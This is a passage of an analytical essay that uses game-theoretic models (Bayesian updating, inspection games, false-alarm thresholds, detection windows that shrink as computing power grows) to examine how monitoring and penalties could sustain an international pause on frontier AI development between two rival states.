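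But the players cooperated far less than the model predicts. Even when the other player had a two-in-three chance of being benign and the stakes were most favourable, only 54% of benign pairs ended up cooperating, whereas the model predicts that all would. When the chance was one in three, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Some players were plainly too pessimistic. In one condition with a high chance of a benign partner, cooperating first was worth $0.91 on average and defecting $0.65, yet many benign players defected. Governments may reason more carefully than students, but they also have a harder task, because they must estimate the probability that the other side is benign, whereas the experimenters told the players the exact figure.

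Every player also saw what the other had done in the first round, but a government that can defect in secret could break its opening promise and still appear to have kept it. How convincing a gesture is therefore depends on how well the other side can monitor it.

### How much can monitoring change a belief?

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a rival is cheating, given some piece of evidence. It is the number of cases in which a rival cheats and produces that evidence, divided by the number of cases in which a rival produces it, whether cheating or not.

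Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is cheating. Monitoring has a 32% chance of catching a cheater within a year, about the level at which cheating stops being worthwhile in the running example. After a year, monitors have found nothing. Out of 1,000 rivals like B, 100 would be cheating and monitors would miss 68 of them, while the other 900 would be complying. The chance that B is cheating is now 68/968, or about 7%. A's suspicion falls only a little because monitors would miss most cheaters in a year.

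After five years without a detection, the estimated probability that B is cheating would fall to 1.6%, but only if any cheating began at the start and each year gave an independent 32% chance of catching it. Inspectors who miss a well-hidden site once will probably miss it again, and a rival with a clean record can start cheating in the sixth year.

The 32% may also be too generous. As *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, a cheat will choose the route least likely to be caught, so a system of checks detects violations about as well as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 10% at a hidden site, a cheat would use the hidden site, and a year without a detected violation would lower the estimated probability of cheating only from 10% to 9.1%.

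Alarms are stronger evidence, but they can be false. If monitors wrongly report 5% of compliant rivals each year, then out of the same 1,000 rivals they would report 32 of the 100 that cheat and 45 of the 900 that comply. After an alarm, the chance that B is cheating is therefore 32/77, or 42%.

With T = 2.0, A should keep complying after one alarm, because the 58% chance that B is honest is still above the 44% threshold. A second alarm from an independent source would raise the chance that B is cheating to 82%, and A should then race. If A had initially put the chance of cheating above about 16%, a single alarm would have been enough to justify racing, so two governments with different initial suspicions could rationally respond to the same alarm in opposite ways.

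If B learns of the alarm, it has to consider whether A still trusts it, and it may restart its own programme as a precaution. A can foresee this, so one false alarm could end an agreement that both sides were keeping, even if each still thought the other was probably honest.

### Does it help to know how advanced the rival is?

A government tempted to defect also has to estimate its chance of winning. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as an agreement, and the chance of catastrophe without an agreement is 10%. Defection then looks rational only to a player that puts its odds of winning at about three to one or better. This follows if losing and catastrophe both count as zero, since the required chance of winning is 1/(0.9 × 1.5), or 74%. Two badly informed governments can both believe they have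 a 74% chance of winning, even though at most one can be right. This is a reason to want each side to know more about the other.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures the enmity between the teams. When μ is large, capability mostly decides who wins, so a team gains little by reducing safety.

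The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In both rows, risk is lowest when neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so danger is greatest when both teams are weak. When both capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if its rival is close behind. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Whether private or public knowledge of capabilities is riskier depends on μ and e.

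In that model, the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck. A parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, sets how much a small lead improves a state's odds. With a lead of 0.5, a state wins 62% of the time if m = 1 and 95% of the time if m = 6. In the case the paper plots, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. When a small lead decides the race, two states that know they are close give up safety to get ahead. When luck matters more, giving up safety helps them less, and states that learn they are far apart compete less.

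Emery-Xu and colleagues find both effects in history. In the late 1950s the United States Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have slowed that race. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect, because it revealed how far the Soviet satellite programme had come and President Eisenhower sped up an American one that had been a low priority. South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had six by 1990, but it set off no race with its rivals because it kept them secret. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because nobody has measured m for any of them.

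Both models show how knowledge of capabilities changes the danger of a race, and so the payoff R, but neither model includes p, because neither includes a promise that a party could keep or break. Evidence that B has kept its promise raises p and makes A more willing to comply. Evidence that B is only a few weeks behind may make A less willing, because a short hidden training run could then put B ahead. One inspection can produce both kinds of evidence, because an inspector who counts B's chips to check that none are missing also learns how many B has. Keeping capabilities secret would avoid this, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

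A race is most dangerous when the countries are evenly matched, but that may also be when a pause is easiest to sustain. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equal countries can sustain a mutual pause once the harm from losing control is 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If the follower has only a 12% chance of winning when both pause, the harm must be 3.6 times that value. Learning that the countries are unequal would reassure the leader but tempt the follower to defect.

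### When the two sides disagree about the danger

The two governments may disagree about how bad a race would be. Suppose that, in the RAND model with a racing edge of 16, A puts the shared cost at 40 and B puts it at 20. A needs to be 40% sure that B will comply, while B needs to be 80% sure of A. The agreement must therefore provide enough reassurance for the less worried government. If B put the cost at 10, no amount of reassurance would be enough, because B would be in a prisoner's dilemma. If A then assumed that B shared its fears, A would comply and B would exploit it.

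*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) also expects the strength of these beliefs to matter. It argues that states in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept intrusive inspections because they strongly believe in the danger. It assumes that states willing to negotiate limits on AI would probably share such a belief, and notes that leading AI figures from both the United States and China signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. But those figures are not governments. A government that planned to cheat would also be willing to negotiate, so in the reassurance model, joining talks does little to reassure the other side.

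Governments that agree the technology is dangerous may still disagree about whose version is worse. A country that thinks its own system is safer has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This premium doubles when the harm from catastrophe doubles. In the RAND model, by contrast, doubling the shared cost from 20 to 40 halves how confident a country must be that the other will comply before it complies itself. New evidence of danger could therefore make a government more willing to pause if it blames the technology, but more eager to deploy first if it blames its rival's carelessness.

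## How likely must detection be to deter cheating?

In the running example, a country gains by cheating even a rival it fully trusts, so trust alone cannot hold the agreement together. Detection can, if it is likely enough. Suppose that the rival detects a secret programme in time with probability d and then restarts its own work, which leaves both countries in a race worth R to each. The cheater expects dR + (1 − d)T, and complying pays at least as much when

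d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The numerator is the gain from a successful violation, and the denominator is the difference in payoff between a successful violation and a failed one. In the running example, the fraction is 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

In 1979 the United States intelligence community would have rated monitoring of this quality poorly. According to O'Neill (1991), *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, its scale defined "low" confidence as a 10% to 50% chance of detection and "high" confidence as a chance of 90% or more.

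The 32% requirement depends heavily on the size of the prize, T. It would rise to 70% if T were 6 and 83% if T were 10, so anyone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that a hidden lead would be decisive should want much better monitoring. The formula also assumes that the rival is complying. If each side monitors the other equally well and a country is only 50% sure that its rival is complying, d must reach 42% before complying is its better choice, because complying might leave it with S. At 90% confidence the figure is 33%, so with these payoffs doubt about the rival matters less than the size of the prize.

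### Deterring a cheat and stopping one

A 32% chance of detection makes cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68% of the time, as Gan points out. Ensuring that cheating fails is much more expensive than deterring it. In Gan's model, raising detection from 32% to 90% takes six times as much monitoring. At the assumed prices, this would cost each country about 5.2, while the whole gain from the agreement is 1.5.

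Deterrence may be enough if the rival's payoffs are what they seem. But if its T is really 4.0, deterring it takes a 50% chance of detection, so it cheats when the chance is 32%. The country that kept its promise then expects a payoff of 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 0.6 = 0.73, less than the 1.0 it would have had from an open race.

How much this should worry a government depends on S. With S at 0.6, joining is still better than an open race unless the chance of facing such a rival is above about 85%. If falling behind were a catastrophe, with S at −5, that threshold would drop to about 27%. A government that sees falling behind as a catastrophe has good reason to ask for more than deterrence, even if that requires large sacrifices.

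### When monitors accuse an honest country

Gan assumes that every finding is true. But if a false alarm leads the other side to race, an honest country gets R instead of C. Suppose that only one country is under monitoring, with a false alarm rate of f. It expects (1 − f)C + fR from complying, so the compliance condition becomes

d(T − R) − f(C − R) ≥ T − C.

With a false-alarm rate f of 10%, the detection probability d must be at least 0.85/2.2, or about 39%, to deter cheating. False alarms weaken deterrence because they make honesty less rewarding. Equivalently, a cheater's chance of avoiding an alarm must be no more than 68% of an honest country's chance.

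If monitors watch both countries, the detection probability needed to deter cheating depends on what a cheater does when monitors wrongly accuse its rival. If any alarm ends the agreement for everyone, 39% is still enough. If the cheater can ignore the false alarm and keep cheating in secret, the required probability rises to about 45%.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, derive a condition of the same form, but they assume that a false alarm hurts an honest party less than a true alarm hurts a cheat. This would hold if an accused country could prove its innocence by opening the suspicious building. If doing so halved the harm from a false alarm, the required probability of detection in the running example would fall from 39% to 35%.

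### Where to set the alarm

Monitors usually find ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained power line or a discrepancy in a chip shipment, and rarely clear proof. Someone must therefore decide how much evidence justifies an accusation. Lowering that threshold catches more cheats but also leads to more accusations against honest countries.

*Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats this problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. An inspector trades false positives against misses, as a statistician does when testing a new drug, but the inspected country chooses its conduct with the test in mind.

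Suppose that monitors reduce their evidence to one suspicion score. Scores vary by chance in a bell curve, and a cheat's score is on average one standard deviation higher than an honest country's. These are invented figures, applied to the running example with one side under monitoring:

| Alarm threshold (standard deviations above the honest average) | False alarms | Detection | Detection needed | Deters? | Value of complying |
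|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2% | 16% | 33% | No | 2.47 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 31% | 36% | No | 2.40 |
| 1.29 | 10% | 39% | 39% | Just | 2.35 |
| 1.0 | 16% | 50% | 43% | Yes | 2.26 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 53% | Yes | 2.04 |

If T is 3.2, the best threshold is 1.29, the highest one that still deters cheating, because any lower threshold only adds false alarms. But it leaves no margin for error in T, so if T is actually 3.4, the country cheats. A threshold of 1.0 would deter any country with a T up to about 3.5, and it lowers the value of complying by only 0.09. That seems worthwhile, given how little anyone knows about T.

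Monitors can deter cheating with far fewer false alarms when the evidence is better. If the two averages were two standard deviations apart, the false alarm rate could be below 1%. If they were only half a standard deviation apart, it would have to be about 38%.

O'Neill plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold and calls the result an identification curve. The curve is meant to separate the monitoring system's capability from a government's choice of threshold, which depends on that government's fears and values. A detection rate alone doesn't separate them, because any system can "detect" every violation if its user accuses everyone.

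### The inspection game

So far, monitoring has been automatic. In practice, a government also decides whether to inspect, and inspecting costs money and reduces goodwill. Suppose that sending inspectors lowers A's payoff by 0.1, that inspectors always find any violation, and that B decides whether to cheat at the same time as A decides whether to inspect.

| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
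| **A inspects** | A gets 2.4, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.9, B gets 1.0 |
| **A does not inspect** | A gets 2.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 0.6, B gets 3.2 |

No cell is stable. If A always inspects, B complies, so A could save money by not inspecting. But if A stops inspecting, B cheats, and A wants to inspect again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

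B is indifferent between cheating and complying when A inspects with probability (T − C)/(T − R), the same 32% as before. A is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when the expected benefit of an inspection equals its cost of 0.1. An inspection helps A only if B is cheating, in which case it raises A's payoff from 0.6 to 1.0. B therefore cheats with probability 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

That 25% depends only on A's costs and payoffs, since it equals the cost of an inspection divided by R − S. If the caught cheater's payoff fell from 1.0 to zero, A would inspect less often (22% of the time), and B would cheat just as often as before. Cutting the cost of an inspection to 0.04 would reduce cheating to 10%. If an inspection cost more than 0.4, A would never inspect and B would always cheat.

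Governments don't decide at random whether to violate treaties, so the 25% is easier to accept as A's estimate of the chance that B is cheating. At 25%, A has only just enough reason to inspect. If A's estimate were higher, it would inspect constantly, and B would stop cheating.

In Dresher's game, the inspector can also run out of inspections. The general solution in von Stengel shows that how finely a treaty divides the time matters, even when inspections cover the same share of it. On Dresher's scale of −1 to +1, an inspector expects −0.33 with one visit for two periods and −0.18 with six visits for twelve. Later work made the game more realistic. Maschler included the harm to the inspector when a violation is caught, since it means the treaty has failed to deter, and Avenhaus and Canty included how quickly an inspector finds a violation.

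### What changes if the inspector commits in advance

Suppose A announces, before B chooses, that it will decide each inspection by lottery, with a slightly over 32% chance of inspecting. B now does better by complying. A's expected payoff rises from 2.03 to 2.47, although it inspects no more often than before. The gain comes entirely from B no longer cheating, which it previously did 25% of the time.

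Only the inspector has this advantage. Ferguson and Melolidakis note in *On the Inspection Game* that in arms control an inspector can reasonably announce a random strategy, but the other side cannot. A government can hardly declare that it will break a treaty with a given probability.

A committed inspector can still run out of visits. In the two-period version of Dresher's game, it uses its only visit in the first period one time in three, and the country then cheats safely in the second. Without commitment, the country cheats successfully four times in nine.

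The number of inspections was a live question when this work began. In the early 1960s, according to O'Neill, the test-ban talks were reaching an impasse over seven inspections a year, which the Americans demanded, or three, which the Soviet Union offered. Dresher's model gives a rough idea of what was at stake. Suppose there are n occasions in a year when a country could hide one illegal test, m inspections, and a penalty for failure as large as the gain from success. Under the best committed schedule, the chance of a successful violation is

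C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) here stands for the number of ways to choose m things from n. With 20 occasions, the chance is 72% for three inspections and 37% for seven. Von Stengel suggests, as an extension, that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspection and draw the dates by a public lottery. The country would then never know that the last visit had passed.

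A promise to inspect is fairly easy to keep. Once B is complying, A would like to save the 0.1 by not inspecting, but a standing inspectorate with its own budget would take that choice away. A promise to respond to every alarm is much harder to believe. O'Neill objects that it would sometimes force an inspector to accuse a country it believes is innocent, when it would do better to stay silent, so he leaves this kind of commitment out of his model.

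The objection is serious in the running example. After an alarm, A gets 1.0 if it openly restarts. Staying paused gives it 2.5 if the alarm is false and 0.6 if B is cheating. Restarting is better only if A is at least 79% sure that B is cheating. But if monitoring deters all cheating, every alarm is false, and A knows it. A would then ignore the alarm, and B would cheat because it expects A to do so.

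Monitors with a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 10% comfortably satisfy the compliance condition. But if A cannot commit to responding, then in the mixed equilibrium B cheats 43% of the time and A responds to 74% of alarms. With a false alarm rate of 1%, cheating falls to 7%. The 39% threshold therefore applies to governments that can commit to responding. For governments that cannot, a low false alarm rate matters more than the compliance condition suggests, because it makes alarms believable. A clause that automatically restarted development after an alarm would supply the commitment, though false alarms would trigger it too.

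### Does better detection always help?

Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, asks when an arms agreement is worth having and what can sustain it if monitoring is sometimes wrong and no outside power enforces the terms. He lets the two sides move either simultaneously or in turn and examines how changes in monitoring technology affect both cheating and the use of the technology. Several of his results are paradoxical, the best known being that the inspector uses the technology less often as it improves.

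The costly inspection game above reproduces this. If an inspection finds a violation only half the time, A must inspect 64% of the time to keep B indifferent between cheating and complying, and B cheats 50% of the time. If inspections find 90% of violations, A inspects 35% of the time and B cheats 28% of the time, so an inspectorate that makes fewer visits after buying better equipment has not necessarily become lax.

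In that game better detection reduces cheating. It does not always do so. O'Neill's model has an inspector who sees a signal of "guilty" or "innocent", cannot commit, and does not know exactly how tempted the other side is. Two of his examples compare an old signal with one that is better in both respects:

| | Violators flagged | Compliers flagged | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example, old signal | 30% | 20% | 53% |
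| First example, new signal | 76% | 10% | 12% |
| Second example, old signal | 44% | 20% | 12.5% |
| Second example, new signal | 46% | 10% | 14.3% |

In the second example, the new signal is mainly better at clearing the innocent. The inspector therefore accuses less readily, and false accusations fall from 24% to 10%. The other side responds by cheating slightly more. Both sides still prefer the new signal because honest parties face fewer false accusations. Cheating rates alone are therefore a poor measure of a monitoring system.

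The first example shows that judging an inspection system by how clear the evidence is after an alarm can be misleading. The old system scores better on this measure, even though it allows more than four times as much cheating. After a "guilty" signal, the inspector is 63% sure of a violation under the old system and only 50% sure under the new one, because cheating has become so unlikely that a false alarm is a good explanation. Clearer evidence was a US goal in 1981, when Eugene Rostow, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said the government would seek provisions to limit ambiguous situations.

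### Why not punish harder?

If detection is hard to improve, a treaty might raise the penalty instead. Suppose a country reported by monitors loses an extra amount F, on top of what it loses when racing resumes. If there are no false alarms, an honest country never incurs this penalty, and a large enough F deters cheating for any detection probability d above zero.

False alarms change this, because the honest country now pays F with probability f. Complying beats cheating when

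F ≥ [(T − C) + f(C − R) − d(T − R)]/(d − f),

provided that d is larger than f. Joining the agreement beats staying out, where the country gets R, only when

F ≤ (1 − f)(C − R)/f.

The first line is the compliance condition with a penalty added, and the second is a participation condition. In the running example, with one side under monitoring, they give these limits:

| Detection | False alarms | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty an honest country accepts |
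|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 4.1 | 13.5 |
| 15% | 10% | 10.4 | 13.5 |
| 12% | 10% | 29.3 | 13.5 |
| 12% | 1% | 4.1 | 148.5 |

In the third row, no penalty works. Any penalty harsh enough to deter cheating would also keep honest countries from signing, and only governments that underestimated the risk of a false alarm would join. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the probability of detection has to reach about 14% before any penalty can satisfy both conditions.

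Even a workable penalty makes honest membership less valuable. In the second row, the smallest effective penalty reduces that value from 2.35 to 1.31, not far above the 1.0 from having no agreement. Cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% helps more than any increase in the penalty could. At 12% detection, an agreement is impossible with 10% false alarms, but with 1% a penalty of 4.1 can sustain one, and an honest member would still expect 2.44.

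## How quickly must secret defection be found?

The chance of finding a secret programme in time depends on how hard monitors look and how long they have before the programme yields a lead the other side can't undo. Gan models search effort and available time separately and finds that the available time shrinks during a pause, even if neither country's best system changes. An agreement that is easy to enforce in its first year may therefore cost more to enforce in its third year than either country gains from it.

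### Building the four payoffs

The numbers in the running example are assumptions. Surviving is worth Y = 1 to a country, and sole strategic control is worth a further Z = 4. A successful defector gets all the control, but if both countries comply or both race, each gets a share h = 1/2. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by K = 0.8, and pausing lowers it by k = 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is q0 = 10% if neither country develops AI, q1 = 20% if one does, and q2 = 40% if both do. A catastrophe wipes out the value of survival and control, but K or k is still deducted.

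- C = (1 − q0)(Y + hZ) − k = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = (1 − q1)(Y + Z) − K = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = (1 − q2)(Y + hZ) − K = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = (1 − q1)Y − k = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

If both countries comply instead of racing, each gains 1.5, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from savings on development.

### The moves and the three conditions

The leader first proposes a monitoring level, m, the average number of findings per month that monitors would make against a cheat. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each pays 27m in advance, then secretly chooses whether to pause or develop. When only one of them develops, a finding may come at any moment, and the chance of one is the same each month however long the programme has been running. If a finding comes within the response window of w months, the wronged country decides whether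 to restart or keep waiting. Restarting gives both countries R. If it waits, or if no finding comes in time, the cheat gets T and the other country gets S.

First, the threat to restart must be credible. Restarting pays when R is greater than S, which with these formulas means

(1 − q2)hZ > (K − k) + (q2 − q1)Y.

The left side is the control that a country regains by restarting, weighted by its chance of surviving to use it. The right side is the extra cost of development and the extra danger to the country's survival. In the running example, the left side is larger (1.2 versus 0.8), so the threat is credible.

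Next comes the choice to cheat. The chance that no finding arrives within w months is e^(−mw), so a cheat expects e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R. Complying is at least as good when

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R))/w.

The logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so with a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032 findings per month. This is the static requirement of a 32% chance of detection, spread over a year. At this minimum rate, monitors would take 31 months on average to find a secret defection, and 68% of secret defections would still succeed.

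Finally, both countries must want to join, and neither will if it would spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. So 27m can be at most C − R, which means m can be at most 0.056.

The second and third conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 27 × 0.383/1.5, or 6.89 months. Below this critical value, any monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth. Gan calls cooperation "supportable" when all three conditions hold for both countries. The leader then proposes the lowest m that deters cheating, since more monitoring would cost money without changing anyone's choice.

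### Why the window shrinks

For a follower that cheats, the window is the time it needs to overtake the paused leader. The main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. Gan uses a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. The lag is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The catch-up time is a judgement that nobody has been able to test.

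When the leader stands still, a follower can take twice as long to catch up as the raw lead suggests, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows. In the model, diffusion from the leader closes 10.6% of the remaining gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress. The follower has to cover the last stretch by its own research, which runs at 13% of the leader's pace. If own research keeps a constant speed, catching up takes (1 + u)ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the raw lead, where u is the initial ratio of diffusion to own research. This multiple is almost exactly 2 when u = 4.

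During a pause the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep installing chips. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme launched at month 12 begins its own research twice as fast as one launched at the beginning. Copying doesn't speed up in this way, so the window shrinks by less than half over the year.

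| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Supportable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The window falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both countries would prefer racing, which yields a payoff of 1.0, to paying for inspectors.

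A fixed inspection standard can become too lax over the life of a treaty. Suppose a treaty requires monitors to find any violation within a year, which is adequate at the start. If a follower begins cheating at month 12 and monitors catch it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before being caught.

The danger could grow much faster than in this example. Forethought's July 2026 essay *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the unused computing power to flammable material piling up inside a city that has stopped a fire at its gates. Plan A would let the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase speeds up AI-driven research about fivefold. At that rate, a burst of progress that would once have taken a year could take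 as little as a day, and monitors would need to find a violation within hours. The AI Futures Project accepts that a long international agreement would cause unused computing power to build up in this way.

### What would buy more time?

At half the monitoring cost, a window of 3.45 months is long enough, and cooperation remains supportable through month 31.8. The model stops applying after that, rather than cooperation failing, because the example assumes a 36-month pause and the scheduled restart comes before a cheat could overtake. At double the cost, no agreement can begin. The last supportable date also depends on how quickly the leader can restart its programme. It is month 14.8 if the restart takes one month and month 10.9 if it takes two.

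Another option is to make the pause safer. Gan considers a treaty that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader and verifies that it does. In the model, this reduces the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the running example lowers q0 from 10% to 6.8% and raises C to 2.6. A higher C makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The change is worth making as long as verifying the safety research adds no more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

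This result depends on safety research helping only the countries that comply, but a country that starts to cheat keeps what it learned during the pause. If q1 and q2 also fell by just a tenth, T and R would rise, and the last supportable date would be about month 18, slightly earlier than without the safety research. Matched research may well be worth having for its own sake, but the extra six and a half months are an optimistic estimate of how much it helps enforcement.

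Halving the rate of diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3 months. Slowing diffusion would be hard to combine with Plan A, which makes AI research public so that each side can see what the other is doing.

The most direct remedy is to stop adding chips. If computing power stopped growing when the pause began, the window in the model would be about 15 months, because the follower would also gain no chips while catching up, and it would stay that long throughout the pause. Forethought proposes a similar ban on building new data centres and chip factories, while allowing slow progress through better software. It concedes that gaining capability through more chips is probably safer, because large models can do their reasoning in text that people can read, and software advances leak more easily to hidden projects. It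 still leans towards starting with the ban, since governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy them.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower's reliance on copying protects the leader, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. A follower that is six months behind but relies more on its own research catches up sooner. If copying supplies 61% of its initial progress instead of 81%, it catches up in 9.1 months, and cooperation is supportable only until month 8.0. At 41%, it catches up in 7.6 months, and cooperation is supportable only until month 2.5. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need to copy would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement with such a rival could begin only if monitoring were much cheaper, for example at half the assumed cost.

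Without copying, a lead in capability and a lead in computing power can substitute for each other. To start an agreement, the leader must be 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal computing power, 7.3 months ahead of one with half as much, and 4.9 months ahead of one with a quarter. By Forethought's figures, China would have about a tenth of American computing power before a deal and four-sevenths of it by 2040 under Plan A. Under Gan's formula, the United States would need leads of 2.9 and 8.0 months, respectively. Plan A would therefore increase the lead the United States needs, and it would also shrink the country's existing lead because it would make algorithms public.

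Between two countries with equal systems, overtaking is no test at all, because a secret programme puts the cheat ahead on its first day. Gan instead asks how long the cheat needs to build a decisive lead. Suppose that a lead is decisive once it equals 12 months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. The amount of research needed is fixed, but research speed doubles every year, so at month t the window is

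w = 12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−t/12)).

This gives 12 months at the start, 7.0 at month 12 and 3.9 at month 24. Cooperation can be sustained until month 12.4. An agreement could never begin if six months of progress were decisive, while cooperation would last until month 22.8 if 18 months were needed.

The same formula matters for the main example, where Gan derives a window for a cheating follower but assumes a fixed 12 months for a cheating leader. The leader's chips also multiply, and if its window shrinks in the same way, the leader's window becomes the shorter of the two and the date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The date stays at month 18.9 only if a cheating leader would need at least 15.5 months' worth of progress to shut the follower out.

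### How fast will computing power grow?

Doubling every six months means growing fourfold each year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. It reported in October 2026 that the amount added each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the stock will probably grow more slowly in future. According to Forethought, Plan A's own schedule has growth of about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 but only 1.3-fold to twofold a year from 2034 to 2040, a period that includes the pause.

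For two equal countries and a decisive lead of 12 months, the growth rate makes a large difference:

| Yearly growth in computing power | Where the rate comes from | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|
| 5× | Plan A, 2030–2033 | 11.1 |
| 4× | Gan's assumption | 12.4 |
| 3× | World stock in 2025 | 14.8 |
| 2× | Plan A, 2034–2040, upper end | 21.9 |
| 1.3× | Plan A, 2034–2040, lower end | 60 |

At the lowest rate, cooperation could last the whole five-year pause. The model's estimate of 18.9 months is therefore a poor forecast for Plan A, which would slow the growth of computing power before the pause began.

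All of these dates assume that a cheat can use its growing stock of declared chips for secret research. A programme at a hidden site could not grow if inspectors tracked every new chip. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects the two countries to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a military programme using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's equations give a similar result, with a programme that has 1.5% of a full-speed effort's initial research chips, and gets no new ones, taking nearly 12 years to make 12 months' worth of progress.

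The short detection windows therefore apply to large-scale cheating in declared data centres, where inspectors are already present. This is reassuring if the inspectors can tell what the chips are doing. Inspectors have longer to find a hidden programme, but not unlimited time, since Astral Codex Ten also expects chips and algorithms to improve until a few scattered supercomputers can train a dangerous system.

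### When racing is too dangerous to restart

A more dangerous race makes an agreement more valuable, but it also makes the threat to restart the race less credible. In the running example, the wronged country is better off restarting only if the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race is below 53%. Above that, S is greater than R and the game becomes Chicken. The wronged country would then rather fall behind than race, so with better monitoring it would learn of the defection sooner but still tolerate it.

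The scenario behind the model is well past this point. The AI Futures Project's example gives a full-speed American programme a 75% chance of ending in AI takeover, and Gan calculates an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. At that level, R in the running example would be −0.2, and S could be that low only if waiting meant certain catastrophe. No amount of monitoring can deter cheating in these conditions.

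Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the leader would be willing to restart. By month 10.4, the window for finding a defection is too short for monitoring at the assumed price. The agreement is supportable for only about four months between these points. It first has to last through half a year in which the follower is tempted to cheat and the leader would not respond, so neither condition for trust is met. Forethought has a similar doubt about Plan A's harsher threat to destroy the cheat's data centres, which would mean losing one's own.

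A lower risk causes the opposite problem. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk, a two-sided race would raise it to only 28%. The leader would restart at once, but avoiding the race would be worth so little that monitoring could be justified only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if monitoring were half the price.

Completing a long pause would greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe if the danger is anything like the scenario's. In the simulations, a mutual pause lowers that chance from 80% to 27% if it lasts 12 months, to 7% if it lasts 24, and to 2.3% if it lasts 36. A leader that pauses alone can lower it to 29%, but will be overtaken if it pauses for more than 12 months. These figures assume that the first country to finish the transition ends the danger for both, for example by defending against the other's system. If the follower's own transition remains dangerous, a 24-month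 mutual pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

### How fragile are the dates?

Small changes to the illustrative payoffs move the dates a long way. Each row below changes one assumption in the main example and leaves S at 0.6:

| Change | R | Window needed (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 6.9 | 19 |
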